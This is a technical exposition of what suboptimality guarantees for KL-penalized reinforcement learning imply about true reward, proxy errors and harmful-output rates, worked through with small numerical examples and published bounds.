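# What guarantees about a KL-penalized objective imply for true reward and safety

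## The KL-penalized objective and the quantities it might bound

KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains a model to earn a high reward minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model. The penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of language models often use this method after pretraining, with a reward function that scores the model's responses. Theorists have proved many bounds on how close a learning algorithm comes to the best achievable value of reward minus penalty. People who deploy a model usually want to know other things, such as how good its answers are or how often it produces something harmful, and inferring these from the bounds requires extra assumptions.

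*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large-scale training runs that succeeded without an explicit KL term. The bounds apply only when the objective includes that term.

### Policies, KL divergence and the objective

A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. A language model with fixed sampling settings is a policy. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed policy from which the penalty measures distance, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For one prompt, the KL divergence of π from π_ref is

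KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

and for many prompts it is the average of this quantity. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a policy drops half of the reference policy's responses (half by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 2 for every response the policy still gives, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Keeping only a tenth costs log 10, about 2.3 nats. Divergence also adds up along a response: a model that differs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token, on average, has a divergence of 5 nats over 500 tokens. And if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never gives, the divergence is infinite, as Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, remind their readers.

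The penalized objective is

J_β(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where r is the reward function, the expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and the penalty coefficient β is the price of one nat in units of reward. At β = 0.1, a policy that moves one nat away from the reference must gain at least 0.1 in expected reward to break even. The number means little without the scale of the reward, since multiplying both r and β by ten leaves the best policy unchanged.

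The KL figure in a training log may not be the one in the formula. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that their trainer sampled responses at a reduced temperature, with the least likely tokens cut off, but computed the divergence using the model's unmodified probabilities. They treat the logged figure as a diagnostic, not an unbiased estimate. The reference model can also differ. Zhang (2026) measures divergence in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* from whichever earlier checkpoint generated the data. The algebra below still holds, but a small penalty then means that the model is close to a recent checkpoint, not to the original model.

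### The tilted optimum and the suboptimality identity

The policy that maximizes J_β has a simple form. For each prompt, multiply every reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale so that the results sum to one:

π*_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

This is the tilted optimum. To see that it is the maximizer, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

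r(x,y) = β log( π*_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Now substitute this expression into J_β for an arbitrary policy π. The reference probabilities cancel, and for each prompt what remains is

J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*_β. So the tilted optimum is the unique maximizer, and subtracting one value from the other gives

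J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π) = β KL(π || π*_β).

The left side is the penalized suboptimality, written ε below. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains this proof. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), derives the same maximizer with a Lagrange multiplier, but that derivation does not produce the identity. The identity matters more than the maximizer for what follows, because it relates objective values to how similarly two policies behave.

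In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and rewards 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. At β = 0.1, the tilted optimum gives them probabilities of about 0.78, 0.13 and 0.09, and its penalized objective is 0.493. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its penalized objective is its expected reward, 0.454. The gap matches the identity, because the reference policy is 0.39 nats from the tilted optimum and 0.1 × 0.39 = 0.039. At β = 0.02, the tilt is much stronger, and C's probability rises from 0.02 under the reference policy to 0.86.

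### What a typical theorem delivers

Most theorems in this literature guarantee that, given enough samples, the algorithm will with high probability return a policy whose penalized suboptimality is at most ε. In a recent example, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026), the learner knows the rewards but not how actions lead from one state to the next. It draws an equal number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the transitions, and solves the estimated problem exactly. Liu bounds the resulting policy's penalized suboptimality from every starting state. Ji and colleagues study a learner that chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of actions, and bound its regret, which is the sum of the penalized suboptimalities over all rounds.

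The identity has the same form in problems with many steps, where the value gap equals β times the expected sum of the KL divergences from the optimal policy at each state the learner's policy visits. Liu's version discounts later steps. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves the undiscounted version for problems of fixed length.

We can infer little about behavior from ε alone, because the identity bounds the divergence from the tilted optimum by ε/β nats. An ε of 0.001 allows at most 0.01 nats when β = 0.1, but up to 1 nat when β = 0.001. A heavy penalty can even make ε small without any learning. For a single response with a reward between 0 and 1, the untrained reference policy is within 1/(8β) of the optimum, so at β = 10 its penalized suboptimality is at most 0.0125. Liu proves a bound of the same kind for many-step problems.

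Notation varies enough to cause mistakes. Ji and colleagues, like many theorists, write η for 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty, and a regret bound proportional to η gets worse as the penalty weakens. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so its penalty is KL divided by β.

### Four quantities a reader may care about

**Unpenalized reward** is the expected reward E[r] without the KL term. It exceeds J_β by exactly β KL(π || π_ref), so the two can rank policies in opposite orders. In the three-response case at β = 0.1, a policy that always answers C earns the highest possible reward, 0.64. But its KL divergence from the reference policy is 3.9 nats, which reduces its penalized objective to 0.25, well below that of the untrained model. Ji and colleagues accordingly warn that an algorithm with very low penalized regret may not have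 optimal regret in the ordinary sense. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) defines an "unregularized sub-optimality" that drops the KL term but still compares the policy with the tilted optimum, which is an easier standard than the highest reward any policy could earn.

**True reward** is what the designers wanted the reward function to measure. The function they train on is a proxy for it. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, developers add the KL penalty largely to keep the policy near the responses on which they built the proxy, where the proxy is more likely to be accurate. The penalty limits how far a policy can exploit an error in the proxy, but the error remains in the objective J_β, which has no separate term for it.

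The three-response case contains such an error. In the original example, responses A, B and C have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy weights acceptability at 60% and a spurious score at 40%. The rewards above follow from giving C a spurious score of 1 and the other two 0. The reference policy has an expected acceptability of 0.74. The tilted optimum at β = 0.1 raises it to 0.82, because the proxy correctly prefers A to B and C is still rare. At β = 0.02, the tilted optimum mostly answers C, and expected acceptability falls to 0.47. Both tilted optima have zero penalized suboptimality at their respective β.

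When developers learn the proxy from human comparisons between pairs of responses, a high value of J_β is not evidence that the responses are good in any absolute sense. Zhao notes that in the usual statistical model, the likelihood depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt therefore leaves the likelihood, the tilted optimum and ε unchanged, but it shifts J_β by that constant.

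**Constraint cost** is the expected value of a separate cost function, which must stay below a threshold to meet a safety requirement. J_β doesn't include this cost unless developers have put it into the reward. A low average cost can also hide severe individual failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) examines this problem for fine-tuning that makes a model less likely to give the desired safe answer. Suppose the limit on average degradation is 0.1 and any degradation above 1 is unacceptable. If 5% of prompts degrade by 1.5 and the rest stay the same, the average is 0.075 and the model passes.

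Their formal result assumes that degradation is never negative. Under that assumption, the average gives some control, because Markov's inequality implies that at most 10% of prompts can exceed the threshold in this example. But in the standard average constraint they criticize, improvements count as negative degradation and offset the failures. A fifth of the prompts could then degrade by 1.5 while the others improve by 0.3, for an average degradation of 0.06. Their method instead limits the fraction of safety examples whose degradation exceeds the threshold.

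**Harmful-output rate** is the probability that the policy produces an output in a defined harmful set. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a single prompt, using a classifier or human moderator that labels each output 0 or 1. Under this definition, once an output is harmful, it stays harmful whatever text follows. Latif and colleagues average the rate over a set of harmful requests and use an AI judge. The rate is a constraint cost whose cost function takes only the values 0 and 1. J_β has no separate penalty for harm, so if the proxy scores a harmful response highly, the tilted optimum makes that response more likely.

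The rate of unsafe answers also depends on how people run the model. When Latif and colleagues turned on the thinking mode of Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, without changing its weights, it rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. In the theorems, the two modes count as different policies, so a bound proved for one does not apply to the other.

### From a small ε to similar behavior

One general conversion covers all four quantities, provided that they are averages of bounded functions. It uses the total variation distance between two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. Equivalently,

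TV(π, π') = ½ Σ_y |π(y|x) − π'(y|x)|.

If f is a function of the response with values between 0 and 1, the difference between its expectations under π and π' is Σ_y (π(y|x) − π'(y|x)) f(y). This sum is largest when f is 1 wherever π gives the higher probability and 0 elsewhere, in which case it equals the total variation distance. So the expectations differ by at most TV(π, π'). For a function with a wider range, the bound is TV(π, π') times the range, as in a lemma of *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026). The corresponding lemma in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* has an extra factor of two, which this argument shows is unnecessary.

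Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that textbooks such as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) cover, links this distance to KL divergence:

TV(π, π') ≤ sqrt( KL(π || π') / 2 ).

Take π' to be the tilted optimum. The identity gives KL(π || π*_β) ≤ ε/β, and therefore

| E_π[f] − E_π*_β[f] | ≤ sqrt( ε / (2β) ).

The bound also holds on average over prompts, because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average.

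Because of the square root, tightening the bound by a given factor requires shrinking ε by the square of that factor. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.07, so a harmful-output rate could differ from that of the tilted optimum by seven percentage points. Reducing this to one percentage point requires an ε of 0.00002, fifty times smaller. Once ε reaches 2β, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. At such large divergences, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, TV ≤ sqrt(1 − exp(−KL)), is slightly tighter. *On f-Divergences* (2018) puts the crossover at about 1.594 nats.

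The implication holds in only one direction, so a large ε does not prove that a policy behaves badly. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* describes a policy that matches the tilted optimum except for a tiny probability on a response that the reference policy never gives. The two policies behave almost identically, yet the KL divergence is infinite.

The bound compares π with the tilted optimum but does not establish whether the tilted optimum is any good. If C is the harmful response in the three-response example, the tilted optimum at β = 0.1 answers C 8.7% of the time. A theorem with ε = 0.001 then guarantees only that the trained policy's harmful-output rate is between 1.6% and 15.8%, compared with 2% before training. At β = 0.02, a theorem with ε = 0.0001 guarantees a true acceptability within 0.05 of 0.47. Every policy that satisfies this guarantee is worse than the untrained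 model, which scored 0.74, and a smaller ε would only narrow the range around 0.47.

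## From the penalized objective to reward without the penalty

Even when a reward function measures exactly what its designers intended, the tilted optimum does not maximize it, because the penalty favors staying near the reference policy at the expense of some reward. The amount of reward given up depends heavily on how often the reference policy already produces good responses.

Consider a prompt with a checkable answer. A correct response earns 1, any other response earns 0, and the reference policy is correct 1% of the time. The tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), starting from odds of 1 to 99. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the tilted optimum is correct 99.6% of the time. At β = 0.2 the factor is only 148, which gives 60%, and at β = 0.5 it is 7.4, which gives 7%. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general formula.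 If the reference policy is correct with probability p, the tilted optimum is correct with probability

p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β)).

These percentages assume that the algorithm optimizes the raw 0/1 reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on checkable answers, instead subtracts the average reward for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation. When 1% of responses are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the rewards for correct and incorrect answers end up about 10 apart instead of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the success rate for an idealized GRPO that solves each round exactly and doesn't limit the size of an update. At β = 0.5, its formula gives more than 99.99% after one round, compared with 7% for the raw reward. A β from a GRPO run therefore can't be used directly in the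 formulas below.

### A guarantee relative to policies near the reference

Suppose a policy π has penalized suboptimality of at most ε. No policy has a higher penalized objective than the tilted optimum, so for any other policy π', called the comparator,

E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) ≥ E_π'[r] − β KL(π' || π_ref) − ε.

The divergence on the left is never negative. Dropping it gives

E_π[r] ≥ E_π'[r] − β KL(π' || π_ref) − ε.

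If the comparator is the reference policy, the divergence is zero, so π earns at most ε less reward than the reference policy. Each nat of divergence between the comparator and the reference policy adds β to that allowance. For rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is informative only for comparators within 1/β nats of the reference policy, because beyond that the allowance exceeds the largest possible difference in reward. At β = 0.1 the limit is 10 nats, which is the divergence we get by restricting the reference policy to a set of responses that had a total probability of 0.0045%.

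Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, is a practical comparator. It can't give any response more than n times its reference probability, so its KL divergence from that policy is at most log n. At β = 0.01, a policy with penalized suboptimality ε therefore earns at least the best-of-64 reward minus (0.042 + ε). Developers can measure the best-of-64 reward without training anything.

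In the 1% example, many policies are always correct. The one closest to the reference is the reference policy conditioned on a correct answer, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Its divergence from the reference is log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.1, the inequality therefore guarantees that π is correct at least 54% of the time, less ε, but the tilted optimum is correct 99.6% of the time.

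If developers know only that π is within ε of the best policy their model can represent, they must compare π with a policy that the model can also represent. Dymetman gives a small example where this matters. There are 27 possible three-token sequences, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The restricted model chooses the last token from the middle one alone, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model, which spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. Gradient ascent at β = 0.1 still makes the restricted model correct more than 99% of the time, but 97% of its outputs are the same sequence. Developers could not detect this loss of variety from a guarantee on reward alone.

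### The linear bound

Now let π be the tilted optimum, so that ε = 0, and let the comparator be π°, the policy closest to the reference among those that earn the highest possible expected reward R*. The comparator inequality becomes

R* − E_π*_β[r] ≤ β KL(π° || π_ref).

Müller and Cayci prove this in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) for problems with many steps. They trace bounds of this order to Geist and colleagues' 2019 general theory of regularized decision processes. The proof is the same short comparison as above. It assumes nothing about the reward function, and the only property of KL it uses is that the penalty is never negative.

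For a single response, the divergence of π° is log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's total probability of giving a best response. In the example, the bound is β log 100:

| β | Correct under the tilted optimum | Reward given up | Linear bound | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 0.0000002 | 0.23 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.0045 | 0.46 | 4.56 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 2.09 |
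| 0.5 | 7% | 0.93 | 2.30 | 0.08 |

At β = 0.1, the bound is about a hundred times too large. Most of the excess comes from the divergence dropped in the derivation: the bound charges the comparator for its distance from the reference but gives the tilted optimum no credit for its own. Müller and Cayci also state a version that keeps this term:

R* − E_π*_β[r] ≤ β [ KL(π° || π_ref) − KL(π*_β || π_ref) ].

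At β = 0.1 the two divergences are 4.605 and 4.556 nats, so the bound falls from 0.46 to 0.0049, close to the true value of 0.0045. At β = 0.2 the bound falls less, from 0.92 to 0.50. Developers can refine the bound this way for any trained policy by estimating its divergence from the reference and putting that term back into the comparator inequality.

### The exponential bound

In the table, the reward given up falls much faster than β. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 shrinks it by a factor of about 20,000. By the example's formula, the reward given up is roughly 99 exp(−1/β) when β is small.

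Müller and Cayci prove that this happens in every finite discounted decision process, a problem with finitely many states and actions in which each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before. They assume that the reference policy gives every action some probability and that the process can reach every state. The rate depends on the advantage gap Δ, which is the smallest amount of total discounted reward that a suboptimal action costs, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. For β up to 1, they show that

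R* − E_π*_β[r] ≤ C (1/β)^c exp(−Δ/β),

where C depends on the size of the rewards, the discount and the gap, and c is the divergence of π° from the reference divided by 1 − γ. Their lower bound has the same exponential factor and differs only in the constant and the power of β. So for a fixed problem, no analysis could find a faster exponential rate.

The proof treats t = 1/β as time and follows the tilted optimum as t grows. For a single response, differentiating the tilted optimum's formula gives

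d π_t(y) / dt = π_t(y) ( r(y) − E_π_t[r] ).

A response with below-average reward loses probability at a rate proportional to the probability it still has. In problems with many steps, the advantage of an action under the current policy replaces the difference in parentheses. A suboptimal action's advantage eventually stays at or below −Δ, and the action's probability then decays exponentially. Müller and Cayci use the linear bound to control how far the advantage is from its final value before that point. That error is proportional to 1/t, and adding it up over time gives a logarithm, which becomes the factor (1/β)^c.

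This factor can be large. In the example, Δ is 1 and c is 4.6, so at β = 0.1 the factor is about 40,000 and the upper bound is 9.9. This bound is useless because the reward never exceeds 1, and it is worse than the linear bound of 0.46. At β = 0.05, the exponential bound falls to 0.011, which is well below the linear bound of 0.23 but still far above the true loss.

Both bounds are correct. The exponential bound describes a fixed problem as β goes to zero, while the linear bound covers every reward function at once, including those whose gap makes the loss large at the chosen β. If a wrong answer in the example earned 0.54 instead of 0, then at β = 0.1 the tilt would multiply the odds of a correct answer by only 99, and the tilted optimum would be correct half the time. The loss in expected reward would be 0.23, half the linear bound. Lowering β to 0.05 would cut the loss to 0.0046, as the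 exponential bound suggests. But for any β, some gap brings the loss back to about half the linear bound, so a bound that ignores the gap can't be much better than linear.

### Which bound applies to a language model

Developers rarely know the gap because, as Müller and Cayci point out, finding it requires solving the unpenalized problem first. The gap between the best and next-best responses may also be very small, since a learned reward model gives graded scores. Suppose the possible rewards are 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, all equally likely under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the tilted optimum earns 0.90, which falls short of the maximum by almost exactly β. The exponential decay begins only when β falls to around 0.001, the spacing between rewards, and the tilted optimum already earns nearly all the available reward at much larger values of β.

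The comparator inequality is still useful here, but the best response is a poor comparator. Its divergence is 6.9 nats, so at β = 0.1 the inequality guarantees a reward of only 0.31. The reference policy restricted to its top 20% of responses has a reward of 0.90 and a divergence of 1.6 nats, so using it as the comparator guarantees 0.74.

With a 0/1 verifier, no general bound is necessary. Dymetman suggests estimating p by running the verifier on a batch of reference responses, then solving the formula for the β that gives a chosen accuracy. To reach 90%, β must be about 0.45 if the reference policy is correct 50% of the time, 0.23 if it is correct 10% of the time, and 0.15 if it is correct 1% of the time. But prompts differ, and training normally uses one β for all of them. If the reference policy succeeds on a hard prompt once in a million attempts, the tilted optimum at β = 0.1 succeeds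 only 2% of the time. The average loss over one such prompt and nine like the example is 0.10, nearly all of it from the hard prompt. Estimating p for that prompt would also take millions of samples.

A trained policy is only approximately optimal, and how much its shortfall ε weakens the guarantee depends on the argument. The comparator inequality adds ε to the loss. A second argument calculates the tilted optimum's reward exactly, then subtracts sqrt(ε/(2β)), the largest drop in reward that Pinsker's inequality allows. Müller and Cayci's lemma for approximately optimal policies contains a similar square root. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the comparator inequality guarantees 53.8% correct in the example and the second argument guarantees 92.5%. With β = 0.001, the comparator inequality guarantees 99.4%, but the second argument guarantees only 29% because the square root is much larger.

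### How the bound grows with the number of steps

For a problem with H steps, Zhang proves that

V* − β H log(1/p_min) ≤ V*_β ≤ V*,

where V* is the highest expected reward without a penalty, V*_β is the best penalized value, and p_min is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any available action. The upper bound holds because the penalty is never negative. For the lower bound, take a best policy that always chooses one definite action in each state. At each step its divergence is the logarithm of one over the reference probability of that action, which is at most log(1/p_min), and there are H steps to pay for. The tilted optimum's reward without the penalty also lies between V*_β and V*, so the same range applies to it.

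Bounds for discounted problems have a similar form. *Finding the Near Optimal Policy via Adaptive Reduced Regularization in MDPs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound of β/(1 − γ) times the largest possible penalty in a single state. The factor 1/(1 − γ) acts as the number of steps and is 100 when γ = 0.99. Liu gives βH log|A| for a reference policy that chooses uniformly among |A| actions. Müller and Cayci's linear bound has no visible horizon factor because they multiply both rewards and penalties by 1 − γ, which turns totals into averages per step.

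If each token counts as a step, the worst-case form is too loose to be useful for language models. For a 500-token response from a model that gives some token a probability of 0.00001, the bound is 576 at β = 0.1, even though the reward is at most 1. The bound is this large because using p_min treats every step as if the best policy needed the least likely token. In the 1% example, the filtered model's total divergence is 4.6 nats whether the response has 5 tokens or 500. Over 500 tokens, that averages less than 0.01 nats per token, and the linear bound is still 0.46.

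The growth actually occurs when a task requires something unlikely at every stage. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance of getting each stage right, independently, and earns a reward of 1 only if all the stages are right. The filtered model's divergence is then 4.6 nats per stage. At β = 0.1, the tilted optimum succeeds 99.6% of the time with one stage, 69% with two and 2% with three. If each stage instead earned its own reward of 1, the tilted optimum would lose 0.0045 of reward per stage. The total loss would still grow with the number of stages but would remain the same share of the available reward.

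Choosing β from the linear bound can therefore make the penalty needlessly weak. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 in the single-stage example, the bound requires a β of about 0.002, although a β of 0.109 also keeps the loss within that limit. Liu notes that choosing β small enough for the worst case also means losing the faster learning rates that the penalty makes possible.

Yang and colleagues propose starting with a larger β and halving it in stages, with each stage continuing from the previous stage's policy. If the algorithm solves each stage accurately enough, the part of their bound that comes from the penalty halves each time. For projected gradient ascent, they show that the number of iterations needed to come within α of the best unpenalized reward then grows as 1/α, compared with 1/α² in their guarantee for a single small β.

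## Fast learning rates and what they measure

A learner must estimate rewards from noisy samples before it can approximate the tilted optimum. Without a KL penalty, finding a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case, so making ε ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples. With the penalty, about 1/(βε) samples can be enough to find a policy whose penalized objective is within ε of its maximum. At a fixed β, making ε ten times smaller then requires only ten times as many samples.

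Theorists measure the same effect with regret when a learner acts while it learns. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds and observes a noisy reward. Its ordinary regret is the highest expected reward of any action minus the expected reward of the policy it used, summed over all rounds. Penalized regret sums the penalized suboptimalities instead. In the worst case, every algorithm's ordinary regret grows at least as fast as √(KT), but penalized regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proved the first logarithmic bound that doesn't require the reference policy to cover the good actions well, and extended it to problems with many steps.

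### Why small reward errors cost so little

Suppose the learner has an estimate r̂ of the reward and uses the policy π̂ that would be optimal if the estimate were exact, so that π̂ is proportional to π_ref exp(r̂/β). Let err(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the error for response y, and let m be its average under π̂. The ratio of π̂ to the true tilted optimum is exp(err/β), up to rescaling. Substituting this ratio into the suboptimality identity gives

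J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) = β log E_π̂[ exp( (m − err(y)) / β ) ].

When the errors are small compared with β, we can expand the exponential. The first-order term averages to zero, leaving approximately the variance of the error divided by 2β. An error that is the same for every response has zero variance, so it causes no loss.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a version that holds for errors of any size:

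J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E_π_mid[ err(y)² ],

where π_mid is the tilted policy for some reward function between r and r̂. Earlier analyses used only the fact that π̂ maximizes the estimated objective. That argument bounds the suboptimality by the average size of the error, which shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, and so it gives the same 1/ε² rate as a problem without a penalty.

In the 1% example at β = 0.2, a learner that overestimates the reward for a correct answer by 0.1 has a penalized suboptimality of 0.0055. If it overestimates by 0.01, the suboptimality is 0.00006, about a hundred times smaller.

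The logarithm comes from adding up squared estimation errors. After N samples of an action, the squared error of its average reward is about 1/N, so choosing it again adds about 1/(βN) to the regret. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows logarithmically, so the total regret for K actions over T rounds is about (K/β) log T. Without the penalty, each choice adds regret proportional to the error itself, about 1/√N, and the total is about √(KT).

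The rates are fast partly because they measure loss in the penalized objective rather than in reward. Consider two actions that are equally likely under the reference policy and whose rewards differ by g. A learner that can't tell which is better, and picks each half the time, loses g/2 in expected reward. Its penalized suboptimality is β log cosh(g/(2β)), a function that Liu uses to prove lower bounds. At β = 0.1 and g = 0.01, the learner loses 0.005 in reward but only 0.000125 in the penalized objective, because the tilted optimum picks the better action just 52.5% of the time. At g = 0.5, the losses are much closer, at 0.25 and 0.18.

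### The two regimes

The same function shows why the fast rate has limits. It is about g²/(8β) when the difference in rewards is small compared with β, and about g/2 when the difference is large. Ji and colleagues work out both cases for bandits with rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action, larger for actions it has tried less often, and then uses the tilted policy for the adjusted rewards. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, its penalized regret and the lower bounds for any algorithm are:

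| Strength of the penalty | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: 1/β at most √(T/K) | (K/β) log² T | (K/β) log(β²T/K) |
| Weak: 1/β at least √(T/K) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) / log K |

After T rounds divided among K actions, the learner knows each reward to within about √(K/T). The crossover occurs when this error equals β. If the error is larger than β, the tilt can turn it into a strong preference for the wrong action, and the problem is about as hard as one without a penalty.

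Ji and colleagues simulated four actions over a million rounds, for which the crossover is at β = 0.002. They tried β = 0.2, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, and no penalty, and recorded the highest regret for each over a range of reward gaps. Without a penalty, regret grew as the square root of the number of rounds. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, more so when the penalty was stronger. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the theory predicts a regret after a million rounds of 20 for β = 0.2 and 2,000 without a penalty.

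Sample counts follow the same pattern. The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues gives a lower bound proportional to the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε². For problems with many steps, Liu proves that the number of samples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

K H³ / (ε max(ε, β)),

where K now counts state-action pairs and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps. The matching lower bound holds unless ε is so large that the problem becomes trivial. In both results, the fast rate applies only when ε is smaller than β. A developer who uses β = 0.001 and wants a penalized suboptimality of 0.01 gets no faster rate from the penalty.

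A strong penalty can also remove the need for deliberate exploration, because the tilted policy keeps trying a range of actions. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves a nearly logarithmic bound for a learner that uses its current estimates with no exploration bonus. The bound contains a factor of exp(2/β), the largest ratio the proof allows between an action's probabilities under two tilted policies. This factor is 7.4 at β = 1 but 22,000 at β = 0.2. In the paper's simulations, the learner without a bonus had lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but the learner with a bonus eventually did better as the penalty weakened.

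### Low penalized regret with high ordinary regret

Ji and colleagues warn that logarithmic penalized regret may not mean good ordinary regret, and the 1% example illustrates this. With "correct" and "wrong" as the two actions and β = 0.2, the tilted optimum is correct 60% of the time. A learner that found this optimum immediately would have zero penalized regret but would lose 0.40 in expected reward per round compared with always answering correctly.

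A learner with logarithmic penalized regret also ends up losing about 0.40 per round, as the tilted optimum does. Suppose its penalized regret over a million rounds is 2,000, which is roughly (K/β) log² T. Its average penalized suboptimality is then 0.002. By Pinsker's inequality, its average reward is within 0.07 of the tilted optimum's, so it loses between 0.33 and 0.47 per round. Its ordinary regret is therefore at least 330,000, whereas a good bandit algorithm with no penalty has a worst-case regret of √(KT), or about 1,400, up to constants. Over a billion rounds, the same calculation puts the average loss per round within about 0.003 of 0.40.

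Penalized suboptimality also doesn't distinguish errors that raise the reward from errors that lower it. A learner that overestimates the reward for a correct answer by 0.1 is correct 71% of the time, and one that underestimates it by 0.1 is correct 48% of the time, yet their penalized suboptimalities are almost equal, at 0.0055 and 0.0062. The first learner gets more reward than the tilted optimum, but its penalized suboptimality is still positive because, at this β, the added KL penalty exceeds the extra reward.

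Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that large language models have improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, and they present this as evidence that KL-regularized training is unusually sample-efficient. Their theorem shows that a learner can approach the tilted optimum quickly. If that optimum is close to the reference policy, reaching it may require little improvement in reward, so the theorem may not explain the improvements seen in practice.

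### Converting back to unpenalized reward

To guarantee a reward within ε of the best possible, a developer has to control both the learner's penalized suboptimality, ε′, and the bias from the penalty. By the comparator inequality, the total loss is at most βD + ε′, where D is the KL divergence from the reference policy to the closest policy with the highest reward. Splitting the allowance equally gives

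β = ε/(2D) and ε′ = ε/2.

Substituting these into 1/(βε′) gives 4D/ε². The fast rate becomes a 1/ε² rate because β has to shrink in proportion to ε. When D is greater than 1, β is smaller than ε′, so the learner is in the slow regime and needs about 1/ε′², or 4/ε², samples. In the 1% example, D is 4.6 nats. Ignoring constant factors, a target of ε = 0.01 requires β = 0.0011 and about 40,000 samples, and a target of ε = 0.001 requires about 4 million samples.

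Regret converts the same way. The bias adds at most βD per round, so the ordinary regret is at most the penalized regret plus TβD. With the strong-penalty bound, the total is about (K/β) log² T + TβD. This total is smallest when β makes the two terms equal, which gives about 2 log T √(KTD), again of order √T apart from the logarithm.

Liu's sample count for many-step problems likewise returns to KH³/ε² once β is small enough to keep the bias below ε. *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, which proves fast rates for imitation learning, explains why such rates don't contradict the 1/ε² lower bounds for problems without a penalty. The two results measure different gaps, and converting between them requires accounting for the bias and how the rate depends on the penalty.

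Lowering β can also make the optimization harder. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) converts a guarantee for a policy-gradient method, which improves the policy in small steps, into one for the original objective. The upper bound on the number of steps increases as the curvature of a function derived from the penalty decreases. For KL, that curvature falls exponentially in 1/ε, so the bound grows exponentially. The method may need fewer steps in practice.

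### When a reward gap preserves the fast rate

The conversion above uses the linear bias bound. Under the exponential bound, which relies on a reward gap, β can shrink more slowly than ε. The derivation below is not a published theorem.

Suppose all wrong answers earn g less than a correct one. Let b be the probability that the tilted optimum answers wrongly, and q the probability that the trained policy does. Grouping responses into correct and wrong can't increase the KL divergence, so

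KL(π || π*_β) ≥ q log(q/b) − q.

If q is more than e² (about 7.4) times b, the right side is greater than q. The left side is ε′/β by the suboptimality identity, so q is at most the larger of 7.4b and ε′/β. This bound is better here than Pinsker's inequality, which has a square root and would require ε′ to be of order βε². The sample count would then return to 1/ε² even with a gap.

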